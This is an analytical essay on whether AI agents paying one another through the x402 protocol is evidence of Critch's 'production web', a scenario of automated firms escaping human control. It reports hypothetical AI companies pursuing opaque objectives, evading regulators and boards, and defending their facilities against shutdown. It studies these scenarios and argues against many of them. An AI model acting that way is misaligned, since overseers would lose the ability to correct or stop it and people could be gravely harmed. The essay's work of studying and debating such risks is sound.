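# Agent-only commerce as a test of production-web scenarios: what scale, growth and composition would show

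## The production-web scenario and what agent-only commerce is

A production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that buy from and sell to one another and can keep running with no input from any company outside the network. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in 2021 as a way people could lose control of the economy without any single AI system seizing it. Some commerce now resembles parts of this scenario on a small scale. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request, usually in a digital coin pegged to the dollar. Agents, meaning software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, can use it to buy data or computing from other software. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*,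 counted about 137 million x402 payments worth $44 million on one blockchain, Base, over 280 days. Such trade could be an early stage of a production web, or it could be a new way for ordinary businesses to pay their suppliers. Telling the two apart requires a fairly exact idea of what the scenario predicts.

### Critch's story

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of the story. In Version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms turn it into management software. The software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can lead their staff directly, even when two employees are in conflict. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management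 jobs at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Firms that hold back become less competitive, which pushes the remaining firms to adopt it.

The most automated companies then begin to negotiate faster, handle more deals at once and bargain more inventively. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small trading economy with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can supply whatever the group needs. One of them writes an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

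Banks run by people are now too slow, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. They produce large quantities of cheap goods. Regulators cannot work out how, because auditors can no longer trace the companies' activity through payments in human currencies. Regulators cannot win antitrust cases in court either, because the legal test is consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well. Even the companies' own directors cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. The companies' real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that were tuned years earlier to yield productive business practices. By the time everyone agrees that these objectives conflict with human survival, nobody can stop the companies, because their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Resources that people need and machines do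 not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, are gradually depleted until people die out.

Version 1b starts with engineers instead of managers. Coding assistants take over software jobs, some companies use them to build automated negotiators, and the web itself later produces the management software. Version 1c changes what banks and governments do. Some banks automate themselves and keep the web's accounts. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Officials who want to shut the web down find that this would take a civil war.

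Competitive pressure to produce is the same in all three versions of the scenario. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant: if one walker is distracted, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Likewise, the ending is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether automated banks replace the old ones or the old ones automate. He therefore expects little from shutting down one company or correcting one AI system.

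In version 1a, the production web's payments leave the banking system, while in version 1c they stay inside it, with reports to regulators. So a lack of payments in digital coins would not count against the scenario in general, and many such payments would not be a distinctive sign of it.

A fourth version, 1d, comes closest to the payment systems of 2026. A fictional company wants more transactions in its new digital coin, so it releases free bargaining software. Developers use the software to build organisations that run themselves and broker deals for a cut. There are five of these organisations by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and within six months they are commissioning factories and mines. Nothing like that happened in the first year of x402. This counts against 1d's timetable if the timetable began in May 2025. A defender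 could say that it begins only when bargaining software is good enough, and Critch takes no position on exactly how fast the events could run.

A reader who commented on Critch's post, and otherwise admired it, raised a more general objection. The stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but real firms with market power can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. The reader thought more work on the scenarios could answer most of this. The objection matters at least for pace, because if slow firms survive for decades, the pressure that drives every version is weaker than the stories require.

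### Other accounts of a closed loop

The idea of companies that trade in a circle predates Critch's name for it. In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander (2016) imagined two such companies. A mining-robot company makes robots from steel and sells them for money or for steel below a certain price. A steel-mining company uses robots to produce steel, which it sells on matching terms. By trading with each other, the two could keep expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

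Alexander doubted that it would happen. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every layer ultimately serves human demand. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He also suggested, tentatively, that people would remain the stockholders of last resort. He thought a loop could still arise by accident. If companies in each of a hundred layers had slightly different goals from those in the layer below, the goals at the top might be very different from those at the bottom. His real-world example of an accidental loop was a pair of pricing algorithms that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This shows software reacting to software, but it is a poor example of a self-sustaining economy because the inflated price fed nothing back into production.

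Critch and Russell (2023) give a reason in *TASRA* why the loop could close without an accident. They sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable, and put the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no one in particular built or directed the harmful system. Their real-world example is from 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

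Critch and Russell's diagram shows a few fully automated industries running in a closed loop of production and consumption, and the accompanying story adds freight and logistics to the 2021 list. The loop forms through competition, which pushes companies to automate internally because that makes them faster, and then to prefer automated partners because a deal moves only as quickly as its slower side. Each firm that automates makes automation more attractive to the firms it deals with. Once the loop is complete, neither production nor sales gives its members an incentive to protect human well-being. They also leave the ending more open than the 2021 story did. In the best case, people organise a shutdown and live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine.

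This claim is easier to test than the 2021 story, because a preference for automated partners should be visible in who buys from whom. It is less clear whether the preference is strong enough to produce a closed loop of automated trade. For example, a fast buyer that needs copper still has to wait if the only copper mine has a human sales department.

In 2024 Critch named the long-run process "industrial dehumanization". The concern is which industries grow, more than who trades with whom. In this scenario, industries that could together sustain an economy without people automate and expand, while industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment, decline. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity and gain power by going along with it, so this could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners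 want. He put the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, mostly in the 2030s, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. These are his personal forecasts and are not based on trade data. Some readers replied that technology advanced enough to run such an economy would probably kill people faster in some other way.

### What counts as agent-only commerce

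Agent-only commerce is trade in which software decides for both the buyer and the seller, and no person approves each transaction. People may still own the software, set its budget and profit from the result, because the definition concerns only who decides to trade.

An assistant that shops for a person usually falls outside agent-only commerce. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by agents, makes a useful distinction between two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished order and approves it, so a person makes the buying decision. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves only a set of limits, and the agent then assembles an order and signs for it, which meets the buying half of the definition. Whether the sale meets the selling half depends on the shop, which under AP2 may or may not use a language model. If a person sets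 the prices and accepts the orders, the sale is not agent-only.

A script that repeats a fixed payment fails for a different reason, which is that the software doesn't decide to pay. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, which interprets the US rules on electronic transfers, describes a preauthorized transfer as one that the consumer authorizes in advance, that recurs at regular intervals and that needs no further action. A person makes the decision once, when setting up the payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) uses a broader definition that would include a simple script if it has authority over a wallet and can move assets or buy services. That makes sense for a study of financial infrastructure, since a script can lose money just as an agent can. Applied to the production web, it would include every standing order, and standing orders aren't evidence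 of whether control over production is passing to machines.

On the selling side, it is not always clear what counts as an agent. Much of what agents buy comes from servers that automatically charge a fixed price set by their owners, which involves very little decision-making by the software. Counting these sales as agent-only commerce requires a loose definition, so any total that includes them is best read as an upper limit.

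Agent-only commerce also differs from a production web. Suppose one person's agent buys groceries within agreed limits from a shop that an agent runs. Software makes the decisions on both sides, but the food goes to a person's kitchen, and farm workers, drivers and a power company helped supply it. Gong similarly argues that an agent may be the immediate source of an order, but the demand behind it still traces back to a person or an institution. The production-web scenario also requires self-containment, which is the share of a network's inputs, including wages and energy, that its own members supply. Trade could be entirely agent-only and still have a self-containment close to zero.

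### How an x402 payment works

Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, such as 404 for "not found". Code 402 means "payment required". According to x402's own release notes, it was almost unused until the x402 protocol adopted it in May 2025. A payment takes four steps, which Coinbase and x402's *Facilitator* page describe in nearly the same way.

1. **Request.** The buyer's software asks a server for something, say a weather forecast.
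2. **Price.** The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the recipient and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. **Signed authorization.** The buyer's software picks one of the options, signs a message that permits exactly that transfer, and sends the request again with the signed message attached.
4. **Settlement.** An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and the terms, and the server does the work. The facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain, waits for confirmation and reports back, and the server hands over the forecast.

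The facilitator never holds the money. It does pay the network fee, as Ling and colleagues explain, so the buyer pays only the price of the forecast. This makes a purchase of a tenth of a cent practical, but it also lets someone send a million pointless payments between two of their own accounts almost for free.

The blockchain records only the last step of an x402 payment, a transfer of coins with a signed authorization. The facilitator appears as the sender of the transaction, so an analyst has to recover the payer from the signature. The blockchain does not record the request, the price, the reason for buying or the kind of buyer. According to Coinbase's *Client / Server Flow*, the buyer can be an autonomous agent, an application that a person operates, or an ordinary program acting for someone. An x402 payment is therefore compatible with agent-only commerce but does not prove that it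 occurred.

The protocol is also becoming less tied to digital coins. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Coinbase had finished transferring x402 to a neutral body with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. It also said the protocol would support cards. Payments that move to cards will not appear on a public ledger, so the public record may cover a shrinking share of the trade.

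### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation can be compatible with a hypothesis and still barely raise its probability. Suppose you put the odds that your neighbours are on holiday at 1 to 10, and then see no car in their drive at noon on a Tuesday. The chance of seeing that is perhaps 95% if they are on holiday, and still 85% if they are not, because they are probably at work. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is about 1.1. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so the probability of a holiday rises only from 9% to 10%.

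Now suppose four days of post are sticking out of the letterbox. The chance of that might be 60% if the neighbours are away and 2% if they are not, a ratio of 30. From the same starting point, the odds of a holiday become 3 to 1, or 75%. The missing car and the post are both consistent with a holiday, but only the post is much evidence for one. A second weak sign, such as a missing bicycle, may not help. If one neighbour drives to work and the other cycles, being at work would explain both absences, and multiplying the two ratios as though they were independent would count the same evidence twice.

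Much of what people say about machine commerce does little to show whether a production web is forming. Payments between agents would probably grow if one were, but they would probably also grow if businesses that serve people had simply found a convenient way to buy data. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, however steep the growth. Trading algorithms on stock exchanges were already dealing with one another in enormous volume by 2010, and no self-contained economy resulted.

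Ling and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller question, how to tell real purchases from manufactured ones. In other markets, investigators look for machine-like timing, identical amounts and many accounts with one source of funds. These signs do little to identify manufactured purchases among agents, because an honest agent is also a machine, pays the same small price repeatedly, and often shares a company treasury with hundreds of others. A far better test is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control, since honest sellers have no need to send what they earn back to whoever funded the buyer.

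The rule applies equally to evidence against the scenario. We would expect trade worth $44 million both if production webs are impossible and in the early years of a real one, so small totals are weak evidence unless the version being tested includes a timetable, as version 1d does. Most of the early events in Critch's story, from management software to faster deals and cheaper goods, would be just as likely in an ordinary economy that is automating and still works for people. The predictions of the two accounts start to differ when automated companies get their materials, power and machines mainly from one another.

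## What a self-contained machine economy would look like in trade accounts

To find out whether automated companies mainly supply one another, an analyst has to know where each company's inputs come from and where its output goes. Economists track these flows with input-output accounting, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to describe national economies. The method works for any group of producers, including a network of agents.

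### How input-output accounting works

An input-output table gives every industry, or every company, a row and a column. The row shows who bought the industry's output, and the column shows what the industry bought to produce it. Goods leave the table when households and governments buy them for use, which is called final demand. Value added also crosses the edge of the table, and consists of the wages, profits, rents and taxes that an industry pays out without buying another industry's product.

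Dividing an industry's purchases by its total output gives a recipe for one unit of output. In *Structure of the World Economy*, Leontief (1973) gave a recipe for producing raw materials in rich countries, using fictitious figures that he aimed to keep to roughly the right order of magnitude. Each dollar of output takes about 34 cents of other goods, 29 cents of labour and 33 cents of other value added. Labour has to be in the accounts because, even if machines took over every company that supplies mines with goods, the mines would still need the 29 cents of labour.

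The method also counts indirect inputs. Leontief's example is the chemical industry, which uses coal directly as a raw material and indirectly through electricity. Similarly, an agent that buys only from other agents may depend on a coal mine several purchases back, and its own payment record would not show this.

The analyst decides where the network ends. As Leontief pointed out, when an input-output table gains rows and columns, some flows that used to cross its edge fall inside it. A table that covers the whole world and treats households as an industry has almost nothing outside it. A claim that a network is self-contained therefore means little unless the analyst fixed the membership rule beforehand. Otherwise, anyone can make the network look more self-contained by adding another supplier that people run. For the production web, a reasonable rule is to admit only companies in which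 software makes the decisions about production and trade.

### Inputs bought inside and output sold inside

Two shares describe how closed a network is. The input share, or self-containment, is members' spending on one another's products divided by their total spending on inputs. The output share is members' sales to one another divided by their total sales.

Critch's definition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* concerns only the input share, since his web still sells cheap goods to people. Suppose its members sell $900 worth of goods to one another and $100 worth to people, and buy nothing from outside. The input share is then 100% and the output share is 90%. The $100 is pure surplus, but the two shares don't show who receives it.

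A factory that makes robot joints might be in the opposite position. If it sells only to automated companies, its output share is 100%, but if it also employs 500 people, a strike would close it. Having only machines as customers is therefore weak evidence about what a company needs.

Taken literally, Critch's wording covers only input from other companies. In his story, the web reaches this stage while many of its members still employ people. A network could meet the definition and still depend completely on its own workers, so a test of whether it needs people has to count wages as an outside input.

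Profits are different, because production doesn't use them up. Leontief made a similar distinction when he treated part of value added as a purely monetary amount with no measurable physical input behind it. Leaving profits out of the inputs also explains how the two shares relate. Members' purchases from one another are the same payments as their sales to one another, so the shares for the whole network are equal if it spends as much on outside inputs as it earns from outside customers. If it earns a surplus, the input share is higher. When profits are thin, the shares will be close. A production web like Critch's would widen the gap between them, because it would keep earning money from people without needing to buy anything from them.

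### An example with two companies

Suppose X and Y are fully automated companies. For each dollar of output, X buys 60 cents of inputs from Y and 40 cents from outsiders. Y buys 30 cents of inputs from X and 70 cents from outsiders. Neither makes a profit. People want $100 of X's product and none of Y's.

X needs $60 of inputs from Y to produce $100 of output. Y needs $18 of inputs from X to produce that $60, X needs another $10.80 from Y to produce that $18, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Across all rounds, X's output equals $100 plus 0.3 times Y's output, and Y's output equals 0.6 times X's output. X's output is therefore $100 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.3), or about $122, and Y's is about $73.

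| | Bought by X | Bought by Y | Bought by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by X | – | $22 | $100 | $122 |
| Sold by Y | $73 | – | – | $73 |
| Sold by outsiders | $49 | $51 | – | $100 |
| Total | $122 | $73 | $100 | |

X and Y trade about $95 worth of goods with each other, almost as much as people spend. Software could decide on every one of those purchases, but the $95 would still fall to zero if people stopped buying X's product. If people doubled their purchases, machine-to-machine trade would also double, even though the network would be no more independent of people.

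The bottom row of the table also requires caution. People pay in $100, and X and Y pay $100 to outsiders. The two amounts match in any network that makes no profit, because all the money eventually leaves to pay for labour, power or whatever else the network cannot make, however many times it passes between members first.

The self-containment of X and Y together is about 49%. If a network without profits has self-containment *s*, each dollar that people spend supports *s* / (1 − *s*) dollars of internal trade, which is $1 at 50%, $9 at 90% and $99 at 99%. Internal trade can therefore grow to many times human purchases before a network can do without people. The ratio of internal trade to human purchases is more informative than the volume of internal trade, because higher human spending alone doesn't change it. But the ratio can still mislead, because splitting X into ten companies, each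 passing half-finished goods to the next, would raise internal trade several times over without any change in production.

### When the network supplies its own energy, machines and decisions

The outsiders in the table might be a power company, a machine builder, a repair firm and some human managers. Suppose an automated power company joins the network, and X moves 20 of its 40 cents of outside spending there. X now buys 80% of its inputs from members instead of 60%. But if the power company spends 90 cents of each dollar on fuel and human engineers, 18 of the 20 cents still go to outsiders one step later. Adding a member therefore reduces the network's dependence on outsiders only to the extent that the member doesn't depend on them itself.

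Statisticians usually count purchases of long-lived equipment as final demand, alongside household spending. A network that built all its own factories would therefore appear to serve final demand, although no person consumed anything. A network could also look self-contained for a year or two only because its servers had not yet worn out. To avoid both errors, an analyst has to count equipment purchases as inputs and spread their cost over the equipment's life.

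Decisions are even harder to trace in the accounts. Human decisions appear as salaries, and software decisions appear as model fees or computing costs. Replacing managers with software moves spending from wages to computing, which makes the network more self-contained only if its members supply the computing. Some human decisions, such as a director's signature or a mining permit, cost almost nothing, yet production may be impossible without them.

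Shares of spending can also mislead about physical inputs, because Critch's definition depends on what the web can do without, and accounts record only what companies bought. If a network spends 1% of its budget on a part that nobody inside can make, it is 99% self-contained by spending but still stops when deliveries of that part stop. Conversely, a network may buy 40% of its inputs from outsiders when it could make them itself for slightly more.

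### A network that can reproduce itself

David Hawkins and Herbert Simon worked out in 1949 when a system of industries can produce more than it uses up. If two industries use none of their own product, the amounts they need from each other per unit of output must multiply to less than 1. For X and Y, the result is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. With more industries, every group of them must use up less of its own products than it makes, counting indirect needs. In matrix terms, if *A* is the table of recipes and *I* the identity matrix, all the leading principal minors of *I* − *A* must be positive.

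X and Y pass easily, even though they cannot survive without outside inputs, because the calculation covers only what they buy from each other. To test whether a network can reproduce itself, an analyst has to list every physical input, including repairs and the work that people used to do, and show that members can produce all of them and still have something left over.

The steel and mining-robot loop from *Ascended Economy?* can illustrate the test with invented numbers. Suppose a robot takes 4 tonnes of steel to build and lasts long enough to produce 10 tonnes. Each robot then provides the steel for 2.5 new ones. Producing a tonne of steel wears out a tenth of a robot, so the product is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is below 1, and the loop can sustain itself. If a robot instead breaks down after producing 3 tonnes, it provides only three quarters of the steel needed to replace it. The product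 is then 1.33, which is above 1, and the loop shrinks however much the two companies trade.

The mathematician John von Neumann used similar reasoning in his 1937 growth model. In his economy, industries make everything from one another's products, workers' food and clothing count as inputs, natural resources are free, and all the surplus goes into expansion. He showed that such an economy has a maximum rate at which all its industries can grow together. If steel and robots each take a year to make, the more durable robots multiply by 2.5 every two years, or about 58% a year. If people bought one robot out of every 2.5, growth would fall to about 22% a year. A web that sells goods to people therefore grows more slowly, unless it spends the money on something it cannot make more cheaply itself.

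Free natural resources are the least realistic part of this. Leontief set the size of rich countries' workforces outside his model because it depends on population and culture, and the output of their mines because resources are limited. A machine economy would change the first assumption because it could make more robots and chips, but it could not make more land or ore. It would have to own these or keep paying whoever did.

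In early 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that amounts to von Neumann's model without workers. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings and power plants, and repair all of it. This is stricter than Critch's definition, because human-staffed companies inside the network would fail the test. Cotra also requires the machines to be in place already, because AI systems that could run a power plant but had no robots at the plant might not get them there in time.

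Cotra thinks the milestone is more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and durability was one of his main reasons. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out isn't worth using, and in the loop above it might never help produce as much steel as it took to build. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand that arrangement. If he is right, self-containment could stay just short of 100% for decades, with enormous trade among machines and people still indispensable.

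### Where a present-day agent service gets its inputs

An agent might sell short research reports to other software. It would buy data, server time and access to a language model, and the data may come from another agent. A record of its payments could show a high share of spending on other software, but tracing where the model fee goes next gives a different result.

Suppose the fee goes to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to sell shares, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. That is about 48 cents of each dollar that customers paid for Claude. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put computing spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

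Other companies supply almost all of this computing. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) lists the commitments in a draft of the filing, including $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's, $31 billion to Microsoft and more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom. According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Cotra noted in the debate that even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC depends on the makers of its lithography machines, who in turn depend on mines, power stations and shipping lines.

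Only part of this spending goes toward producing the agent's reports. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and the rest went mostly to research. An isolated network could cut research and keep answering requests with its existing models. Under the competition that drives Critch's story, it could not go without research for long, so an account of what a competitive company needs should include both kinds of spending.

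Anthropic, one of the most automated companies in the world, also spends a great deal on human work. Epoch AI, a research group, split the company's 2025 spending into about $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for serving customers and $2.9 billion for employees, which puts staff at about 30% of the total. For the Chinese developer Z.ai, the figure was 23% in the first half of 2025. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported that this later bill came to $107,000 per worker each month, which implies about 5,300 workers.

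None of these suppliers qualifies for a network that admits only software-run companies. The agent might look largely self-contained at its first purchase, but most of the money would leave the network at the second. A production web starting from here would have to automate or replace suppliers far back in the supply chain, and the change would be visible in chip plants and power stations long before it was complete.

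Cotra has suggested a way to track this that doesn't depend on prices. Researchers would map the whole chain of production behind AI, count the people it cannot do without, and repeat the count over time. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and asked whether a largely automated system might one day need only thousands. Lee doubted it because the remaining jobs would be spread all over the world. For example, if a resource comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

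Cotra and Lee also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee said that if every employee in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the plants could well take decades. Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI systems on those skills, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Accounts would understate this knowledge because it appears only as part of some technicians' wages, however much output depends on it.

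### Trade inside companies

Suppose the separate companies X and Y merge. The same machines make the same goods, people still spend $100, and outsiders still receive $100. But the $95 of trade between them disappears, because departments of one company don't normally buy from each other in a market. Self-containment, as measured from payments, drops from 49% to zero.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies make some things themselves and buy others. He argued that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating and drawing up contracts. Giving orders inside a company avoids many of these costs but becomes less efficient as the company grows. A company therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as carrying it out in the market or having another company organise it.

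Agents could make companies smaller or larger. Software that compares suppliers and settles terms in seconds makes markets cheaper to use, which favours many small companies trading with one another, but large companies also become easier to manage when software schedules work and supervises staff. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which would make companies smaller only if it cut the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising work internally. Critch's management software does both jobs, so his story doesn't show which effect would be larger.

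There are some signs that AI companies are bringing supply in-house. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. In some cases it will buy the chips itself and pay to equip centres that others operate. Cotra expects more of this, because an AI company whose suppliers automate too slowly can take over their work. But owning a data centre is much easier than making the chips in it, and no AI company is close to covering everything from mines to finished models.

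A machine economy might consist of a few very large companies that make most things internally and buy the rest under long contracts. Seven of Anthropic's computing contracts total $630 billion, about 14,000 times the value of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted. Most of that sum is non-cancellable. If AI's main inputs continue to be bought under such contracts, a record of small payments between agents would omit nearly all of these purchases, even if software negotiated the contracts.

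This limits how much anyone can learn from a low volume of agent trade. Suppose half the probability of a production web comes from versions in which most activity stays inside large companies. Low trade would then be at least 50% likely even if a web were forming. It can be at most 100% likely if no web is forming, so the likelihood ratio is at least 0.5, and low trade can at most halve the odds that a web is forming. The same observation would count for more to someone who thinks the concentrated versions are unlikely.

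The concentrated versions would leave traces elsewhere. A company becoming self-contained would spend less and less on wages and outside supplies per unit, while its physical output kept growing. Unlike with Critch's web, regulators would at least know which company to act against.

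## Whether ownership and consumer demand would keep machine trade tied to people

A machine economy could supply all its own inputs and still belong to people. Its companies would have shareholders and could still pay them. Critics of the production-web story made this point in the comments on Critch's original post, and much of the later argument is about whether the payments would continue and whether people would still decide how the money is used.

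### Whether companies that only accumulate would win

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, each company behaves roughly as if it wanted to maximise production. Critch explained in the comments that he expects this because organisations that use their resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete those that also pursue something else. For example, an organisation that spends money on good relationships between people and their children has less to invest.

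Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this kind of selection is very slow. In his example, a person who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. He thought that keeping people safe and at their current quality of life would take little of such an economy's income, so human owners could afford it without their share shrinking much.

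The size of the fall depends on assumptions Christiano left out. The simplest are that everyone earns the same return, nobody pays tax, and each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income they save. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, the average saving rate is *S* and one person's rate is *s*, that person's share is multiplied by *G*^(*s*/*S* − 1). With Christiano's numbers this is 10,000^(−0.04), or 0.69, so the share falls by about a third.

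One way to get a half is to assume that in each round of investment people save a fraction of everything they own, not only of their income, and that the economy grows by about 73% a round. But the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 10% a round, the same person would lose 98% of the original share, because spending 5% of your wealth every year is much more extravagant than spending 5% of your income. Saving rates normally refer to income, so a third is the better figure, and it helps Christiano's argument.

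Other saving rates give very different results. The table keeps the average at 99% and the expansion at 10,000-fold.

| Fraction of income saved | Growth of own wealth | Share left, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano put the world's actual saving rate at about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate while the average was 99% would become ten times richer but lose almost all of their share of wealth. This is the extreme case, because an average that high means the high savers already own nearly everything at the start. If people owned most of the wealth at first, the average would start much lower and their share would shrink more slowly.

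People whose incomes were growing so quickly would also have little reason to keep spending the same fraction. Suppose someone spends a fixed amount each year, equal to 5% of their starting income, and saves the rest. After the same expansion, their share would be about 4% larger than at the start, because their spending soon becomes negligible while the average owner keeps spending 1%. This fails if machines bid up the price of land, food and energy as the economy grows.

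Taxes could easily outweigh differences in saving. A company that paid half its income in tax and reinvested the rest would grow like the 50% saver in the table, provided the other owners didn't pay the same tax. Christiano noted that taxes already transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example. In version 1c of Critch's story, countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies. They might cut taxes for the same reason, but Christiano expected low-tax countries to pull ahead even more slowly.

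Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he was concerned about the early period. Suppose two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a group within A puts efficiency first. This makes A more productive, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders of either culture, and B can easily gain influence by investing in the efficient group or copying it.

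Christiano asked why the efficient group would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest. He also doubted that production-minded companies would cooperate against everyone else. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival for free would lose business, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. This is plausible, but ordinary companies make such deals too, and Critch's answer doesn't explain why the gains would stop reaching shareholders.

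### Whether an automated company would still pay its owners

A company that does what its shareholders want could automate fully, join the production web, bargain as fast as its rivals and reinvest nearly everything. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its owners' interests. If food or oxygen were running short, it would presumably work as hard to secure them for its owners as it does to secure electricity for its factories.

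Critch answered by describing how a board might stop supervising its company's automated chief executive. At first the board meets the executive regularly and corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, perhaps partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

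Christiano considers it a standard case of misaligned AI when software satisfies its owners at each decision but drifts away from what they really want, so he would fix the software. Critch would put more effort into agreements between companies, because he expects each company to solve its own alignment problem well enough to keep operating, but not well enough to keep people in general safe. Another commenter suggested that the two might be imagining different amounts of work to check a system. If a few people can check a system in two days, a company that skips the check has conceded little to competition. If the check takes a large fraction of the effort of training the system, the system was probably badly misaligned already.

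A company can also raise its share price in ways that harm its shareholders, such as by polluting the air they breathe. Perfect obedience to a board that cares only about the share price could therefore still harm the owners, though regulation can deal with this as it can with any other pollution.

Another reply was that governments would step in. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion of output, and China over $14 trillion. These parties are few enough to negotiate with each other, and honest AI advisers would warn leaders if their people were about to die. Critch still thought there was at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would give up control step by step until people died out. The reply is stronger against a sudden, obvious threat than against a gradual one in which people lose influence each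 year while their incomes rise.

### Whether income from machines would go to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this slower possibility. It argues that AI could replace human work in the economy, culture and government, and that people would lose influence over all three without any sudden takeover.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects in detail to the economic part of this argument. It argues that people would lose their wages but still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, companies can copy them cheaply, so competition should push their pay down to about what it costs to run them, leaving the systems little to save. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds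 to people.

Consumer demand is not a separate safeguard, because people without wages can buy things only with property income, government transfers or savings. Low consumer spending also would not show that people had lost control. In an economy that saves 99% of its income, consumers spend only 1%, so machines could appear to trade almost entirely with each other even if every company obeyed its shareholders.

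The claim about low machine wages is the least secure of the three. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, companies would never grow, because competition would make their costs equal to their revenue. Yet some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. The notes' author conceded that machine wages would probably stay somewhat above the minimum. The reader also expected taxes on machine income to be as hard to collect as corporate taxes, since an AI system could blur the line between its own consumption and a business expense. For example, a tax office may not be able to tell whether an agent bought extra computing time to serve a customer or for its own use.

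All of this assumes that AI systems cannot own property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026), Assadi discusses his case for giving them that right. If a country did so, some capital income would go to the systems, and their saving rates would begin to matter as the table describes. Competition alone doesn't require giving AI systems property rights, because an owner can let software earn money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds (see the notes).

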